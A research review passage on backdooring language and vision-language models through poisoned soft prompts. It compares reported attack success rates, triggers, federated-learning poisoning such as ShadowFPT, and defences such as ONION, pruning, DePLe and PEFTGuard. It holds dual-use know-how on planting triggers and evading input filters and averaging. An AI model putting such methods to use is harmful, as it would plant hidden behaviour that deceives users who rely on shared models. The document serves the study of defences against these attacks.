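Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Unneeded*, did run PPT again, on GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used "cf" as the trigger and only 15 clean examples, each with a poisoned copy. The accuracy columns compare a clean model with one using the PPT prompt, in percent:

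| Dataset | GPT-2-XL: success | GPT-2-XL: accuracy | GPT-J: success | GPT-J: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 80.4 | 92.8 → 88.1 | 95.8 | 95.3 → 94.0 |
| AG News | 58.2 | 90.6 → 57.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 → 76.4 |
| QNLI | 93.2 | 80.9 → 52.1 | 77.5 | 91.6 → 86.5 |
| Twitter | 97.5 | 94.3 → 63.6 | 97.3 | 93.5 → 87.2 |
| OffensEval | 96.3 | 83.7 → 78.7 | 99.4 | 84.7 → 76.5 |
| MR | 98.9 | 88.8 → 50.3 | 96.4 | 90.3 → 84.5 |

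The 98.9% success rate on MR with GPT-2-XL doesn't by itself show that the backdoor worked, because an accuracy of 50.3% suggests that the model gave nearly every review the same label. GPT-J lost less accuracy than GPT-2-XL on five of the six datasets. On SST-2, the result is close to the original, even with 15 examples and a model far larger than BERT.

The clean accuracies are much higher than in Zheng and colleagues' test, although the attacker has even less data. This is probably because Yang and colleagues' attacker starts from a prompt that already does the task well, so the 15 examples only have to add the backdoor. PPT probably started from such a prompt too. On QNLI and Twitter, its GPT-J results are identical to those of Yang and colleagues' own attack with its special features switched off, which suggests that Yang and colleagues used their own code for PPT instead of the original.

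Their full attack adds terms to the training objective that keep the model's behavior close to the original on clean text and push it away from the original on triggered text. It succeeded at least 99% of the time on both models and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. A shortage of data therefore limits PPT's simple training recipe more than it limits poisoned prompts in general.

Both reruns come from papers that present a competing attack, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival method carefully. Results for the same attack can differ widely. Yao and colleagues, who designed PoisonPrompt, report success rates above 90%, including 100% for soft prompts on one task with Meta's LLaMA. When Yang and colleagues tested it with 15 examples, it reached only 31% to 71%. Some of that gap must come from the smaller training set, but the comparison doesn't show whether poor tuning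 also contributed.

*Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared how easily a model can be backdoored under several adaptation methods, without promoting a new attack. For soft prompts, it used nearly the same method as PPT. The prompts had ten vectors, the trigger was the Japanese word "Hikigane", and the models were GPT-2, GPT-2-XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. With 200 to 900 clean training examples, depending on the dataset, the attack's success rate on GPT-2-XL rose with the share of poisoned data, and accuracy fell slightly.

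Those results cover datasets with 4 to 14 classes. Wen and colleagues dropped SST-2 after preliminary experiments because the backdoor substantially reduced accuracy with every adaptation method. They attribute this to the dataset having only two classes. All eight datasets in PPT's main experiments have two classes, and Du and colleagues did not have this problem on SST-2, where they used tens of thousands of examples rather than the 1,000 Wen and colleagues had planned to use.

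## How real the risk from shared prompts is, and what defends against it

PPT only harms people who load a prompt that someone else trained. *LMSanitator*, a paper mainly about backdoors in pretrained models, questions whether many people would do this, because prompt tuning is meant to let users with limited resources adapt large models, and those users can easily train a prompt on their own machine. The paper also objects that the attacker needs the victim's data or something close to it, which an outsider won't have if the data is private, such as a hospital's patient records.

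The first objection is strongest for users with plenty of labelled data. With little data, a prompt they train themselves is much less accurate. When Zheng and colleagues trained clean prompts for RoBERTa-large on SST-2, accuracy was 71.7% with 8 examples per class, 78.1% with 16 and 82.1% with 128. Du and colleagues trained a clean prompt on far more data and reached 93.1%, even with the smaller RoBERTa-base. Someone with a few dozen labelled reviews could gain more than ten percentage points of accuracy by downloading a prompt like that.

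Some users may also pay for a prompt. Like Cai and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues assume a dishonest service provider that trains on data the victim sends, which also answers the second objection. This scenario is less convincing for private data, because anyone worried about privacy would hesitate to send records to a stranger. It also requires the user to run the model, since a dishonest company that ran it for the user could change the answers without a backdoor.

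Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, consider both routes, a malicious service and a public site such as Hugging Face, for medical models that match images with text. Du and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knows the victim's model. Khan and colleagues also tested whether a poisoned prompt works on a model it wasn't trained for. They trained a prompt and an image trigger on MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, and moved both to BioMedCLIP. The success rate was less than ten points below that of an attack trained on BioMedCLIP directly. The attack weakened considerably when moved from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. Because the prompt and the trigger were moved together, the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from the prompt.

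### How much people share

There is little evidence on how often people share soft prompts. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024, with over 100,000 downloads. An adapter is a small file of trained additions to a model. The paper doesn't break the figure down by type, so we can't tell how many of these adapters are soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the input. Its focus is LoRA and its variants, which instead store small updates to the model's weights.

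People also download whole models that strangers have repackaged. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) mention a compressed copy of Llama 2, released by a single user, with 248,317 downloads. The official version had about 1.4 million in March 2024. Using ten training samples, they trained a vector that made the chat model Vicuna-7B produce a chosen sentence word for word on 999 of 1,000 test inputs. The attacker stores this vector in the model file as the embedding of a trigger token, so the victim receives an altered model rather than a separate prompt.

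Training one's own prompt doesn't help against a poisoned model, and *LMSanitator* found that using more training data doesn't either. Poisoning RoBERTa-base took less than 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Du et al., Zheng et al. and Khan et al. all made the poisoned prompts they tested, and none reports finding one uploaded by a real attacker. The attack works in the laboratory, but nobody knows how likely an ordinary user is to encounter it.

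### Prompts trained by many parties

A stranger can also be one of several parties training a prompt. In federated learning, these parties, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. *FedPrompt* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2022) applied this to soft prompts. Du and Liu worked on both *FedPrompt* and PPT.

In each round, every client starts from the shared prompt, trains it on its own data and sends the result to a central server. The server then computes a weighted average:

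$$P_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, P_t^k$$

Here $P_t^k$ is the prompt from client $k$ in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of that client's training examples, and $N$ is the total for all $K$ clients.

Zhao and colleagues tried PPT's attack in this setting, with one malicious client out of ten poisoning all of its training data. With BERT on SST-2, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on the malicious client's own copy of the prompt after one round of local training, but its success rate on the shared prompt stayed low.

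Across all datasets and models, the shared prompt's success rate was between 3.5% and 39.2%. The highest rates were on RTE, where even clean training gave rates of up to 44.5%. Poisoning never raised the success rate by more than 5.8 percentage points over clean training in 48 comparisons, which covered eight datasets, three models and two ways of dividing the data.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the averaging. If all ten clients have the same amount of data, averaging shrinks any change the malicious client makes to a tenth of its size. In the next round, the nine honest clients train the prompt on clean data again.

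But this attacker only changed its training data. A malicious client could also tamper with the prompt it sends, for example by multiplying its change by ten to cancel out the averaging. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for federated learning might still succeed.

Zhai and colleagues built such an attack, ShadowFPT, for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One of the 20 clients was malicious. This client trains its trigger rather than using a fixed one, adjusting a patch of 32 × 32 pixels until the frozen model represents any image containing it much like an image of the target class. It then trains its prompt on images with and without the patch, and sends only the prompt to the server.

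The table gives success rates in percent on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, with text prompts. BadNets here means ordinary poisoning with a fixed mark, and A3FL was the strongest earlier attack on average. Krum and FLAME are alternatives to plain averaging. Krum favours updates close to the majority, while FLAME groups the clients' updates, limits their size and adds noise.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | FLAME | Average over nine rules |
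|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| A3FL | 64.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 |
| ShadowFPT | 92.4 | 84.7 | 93.7 | 90.4 |

The BadNets results agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that ordinary poisoning doesn't survive the averaging. But Blended, another simple attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, reached 24.5% under plain averaging with text prompts and 77.3% when the clients trained text and image prompts together.

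The main result is an increase in the average success rate from 19.81% for A3FL to 90.36% for ShadowFPT, across nine rules for combining the prompts. A3FL's results varied widely, from at most 2.1% under six of the rules to 91.6% under another. ShadowFPT's real advantage is that it worked under all nine.

Much of that advantage comes from the trigger. The trained patch succeeded 49.75% of the time on average even without a poisoned prompt. An attacker can adjust an image pixel by pixel, but a text trigger has to consist of real tokens, which are much harder to optimise. ShadowFPT therefore doesn't overturn the *FedPrompt* result for language models, although it's a good reason not to treat averaging as a defence in general.

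### Removing the trigger from the input

The defence tests described here used related backdoors, not prompts made with PPT, so how well the defences would work against PPT has to be inferred.

Checking the pretrained model won't help against PPT, because the model is clean. *LMSanitator* proposes a scanner that correctly classified 92.8% of 960 pretrained models as clean or backdoored, but it should find nothing in a model used with a PPT prompt.

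Inspecting the input is a better approach. ONION, a defence from 2020, removes words that don't belong. It uses a language model to measure a text's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict. If removing a word lowers the perplexity sharply, that word is suspicious. This method should catch a stray "cf" in a film review.

The *LMSanitator* experiments tested a simplified version of ONION, which deletes every word whose removal lowers the text's perplexity. The backdoors were in the pretrained models and were triggered by rare words. In two tests on RTE, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 35.7% and from 99.0% to 36.1%. On Yelp reviews, it fell only from 86.7% to 66.3%. Accuracy dropped by 2.2 points on average, presumably because the method also deletes useful words.

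These results probably carry over to PPT fairly well, since ONION edits the text before it reaches the prompt or the model. PPT might even do worse than the tested attacks because it normally has a single trigger, while those attacks counted as successful if any one of several triggers worked.

An attacker can respond by choosing a less conspicuous trigger. TrojFSP uses sentence structure as a trigger, which leaves no odd word to delete. Zheng and colleagues write that neither ONION nor RAP, another defence that looks for poisoned inputs, can handle it, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible for ONION, which judges words one at a time. PPT's training method doesn't require the trigger to be a rare string, so a PPT attacker with enough data could probably use sentence structure too.

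### Repairing the prompt

Zheng and colleagues also tried pruning the vectors in the poisoned prompt that seem least important for the task, which is where TrojFSP places its backdoor. With RoBERTa-large, the attack's success rate fell from 99.3% to 40.9% and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.7%. With T5, the attack's success rate fell from 99.6% to 53.1%, and accuracy again dropped by 3.8 points.

Pruning often fails to remove the backdoor because a vector's importance varies with the input, so the defender may remove the wrong one. Pruning also lowers accuracy by 3.8 points, which few people would accept unless they suspected a backdoor. PPT could be harder to prune than TrojFSP because the PPT attacker trains all 20 vectors on the poisoned data, so there may be no single vector to remove.

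Khan and colleagues' defence, DePLe, trains a replacement. The defender needs the suspect prompt and a small set of clean labelled images, 32 per class in their experiments. In the models they study, the prompt goes in front of each class name, and a text encoder $f_T$ turns the result into an embedding. The model then picks the class whose embedding is most similar to that of the image. DePLe starts from a fresh prompt $p$ and solves

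$$p^{\text{robust}} = \arg\min_{p}\; L_{\text{ce}} - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \big\lVert f_T(t_i') - f_T(t_i) \big\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean images. In the second, $t_i$ is the name of class $i$ with the new prompt in front, $t_i'$ is the same name with the suspect prompt in front, and $c$ is the number of classes. Subtracting this term trains the new prompt to move the class embeddings away from where the attacker put them.

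Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, DePLe lowered the average attack success rate from 96.4% to 39.6%. The best result was on COVID X-rays with MedCLIP, where the rate fell from 99.6% to 5.1% and accuracy rose by two points. The defence was much weaker on QuiltNet, a model for tissue images, where the rate fell from 95.5% to 66.6% on one dataset and from 82.0% to 66.4% on another. On the second dataset, JPEG compression of the images lowered the rate further, to 60.2%. Khan and colleagues leave to future work attacks designed to evade DePLe.

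Surprisingly, the attack still partly works against DePLe, even though the new prompt is trained from scratch and is never trained on a triggered image, so it can't learn the backdoor. This is probably because the attacker optimised the trigger together with the original prompt against the frozen model. Like ShadowFPT's patch, such a trigger can push images towards the target class even when the prompt is clean.

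PPT's "cf" does not have this effect. With Du and colleagues' clean prompts, the success rate was at most 10.5% on single-text tasks. Replacing a suspect PPT prompt with one trained from scratch on trustworthy data should therefore reduce the success rate to about that level, without the extra term in DePLe. *LMSanitator*'s first objection implies essentially the same advice. The drawback is that a small training set lowers accuracy, which may be why the user wanted someone else's prompt in the first place.

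### Scanning the file

A scanner that could detect a poisoned file before anyone loaded it would avoid that drawback. Sun and colleagues built one for adapters. They assembled 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier, PEFTGuard, to distinguish them using only their weights. Using it doesn't require knowing the trigger or the task, or running the language model. Its accuracy was close to 100% in most tests, and it also detected backdoors from attacks absent from its training data.

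PEFTGuard covers LoRA and four related methods (QLoRA, LoRA+, AdaLoRA and DoRA), but not soft prompts. The scanner examines the changes an adapter makes to the weight matrices in the model's attention layers, and a soft prompt makes no such changes. Its accuracy on LoRA files is therefore weak evidence of how well a similar scanner would do on a soft prompt of 20 vectors.

There is some evidence that poisoned prompts can look unusual. When Zhai and colleagues plotted the prompts from all 20 clients in two dimensions, the malicious prompt was clearly separate from the honest ones with the older attacks, but almost at their centre with ShadowFPT. Zhao and colleagues had proposed a defence based on such differences, in which the server compares the mean and standard deviation of each client's prompt and rejects outliers, but they didn't test it.

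A server in federated learning receives many prompts for the same task, all trained from the same starting point, so it can compare them to find one that differs. Someone who downloads a single prompt has nothing to compare it with. A site that hosts many prompts could train a scanner as Sun and colleagues did, but it would first need a large collection of soft prompts, each known to be clean or poisoned.
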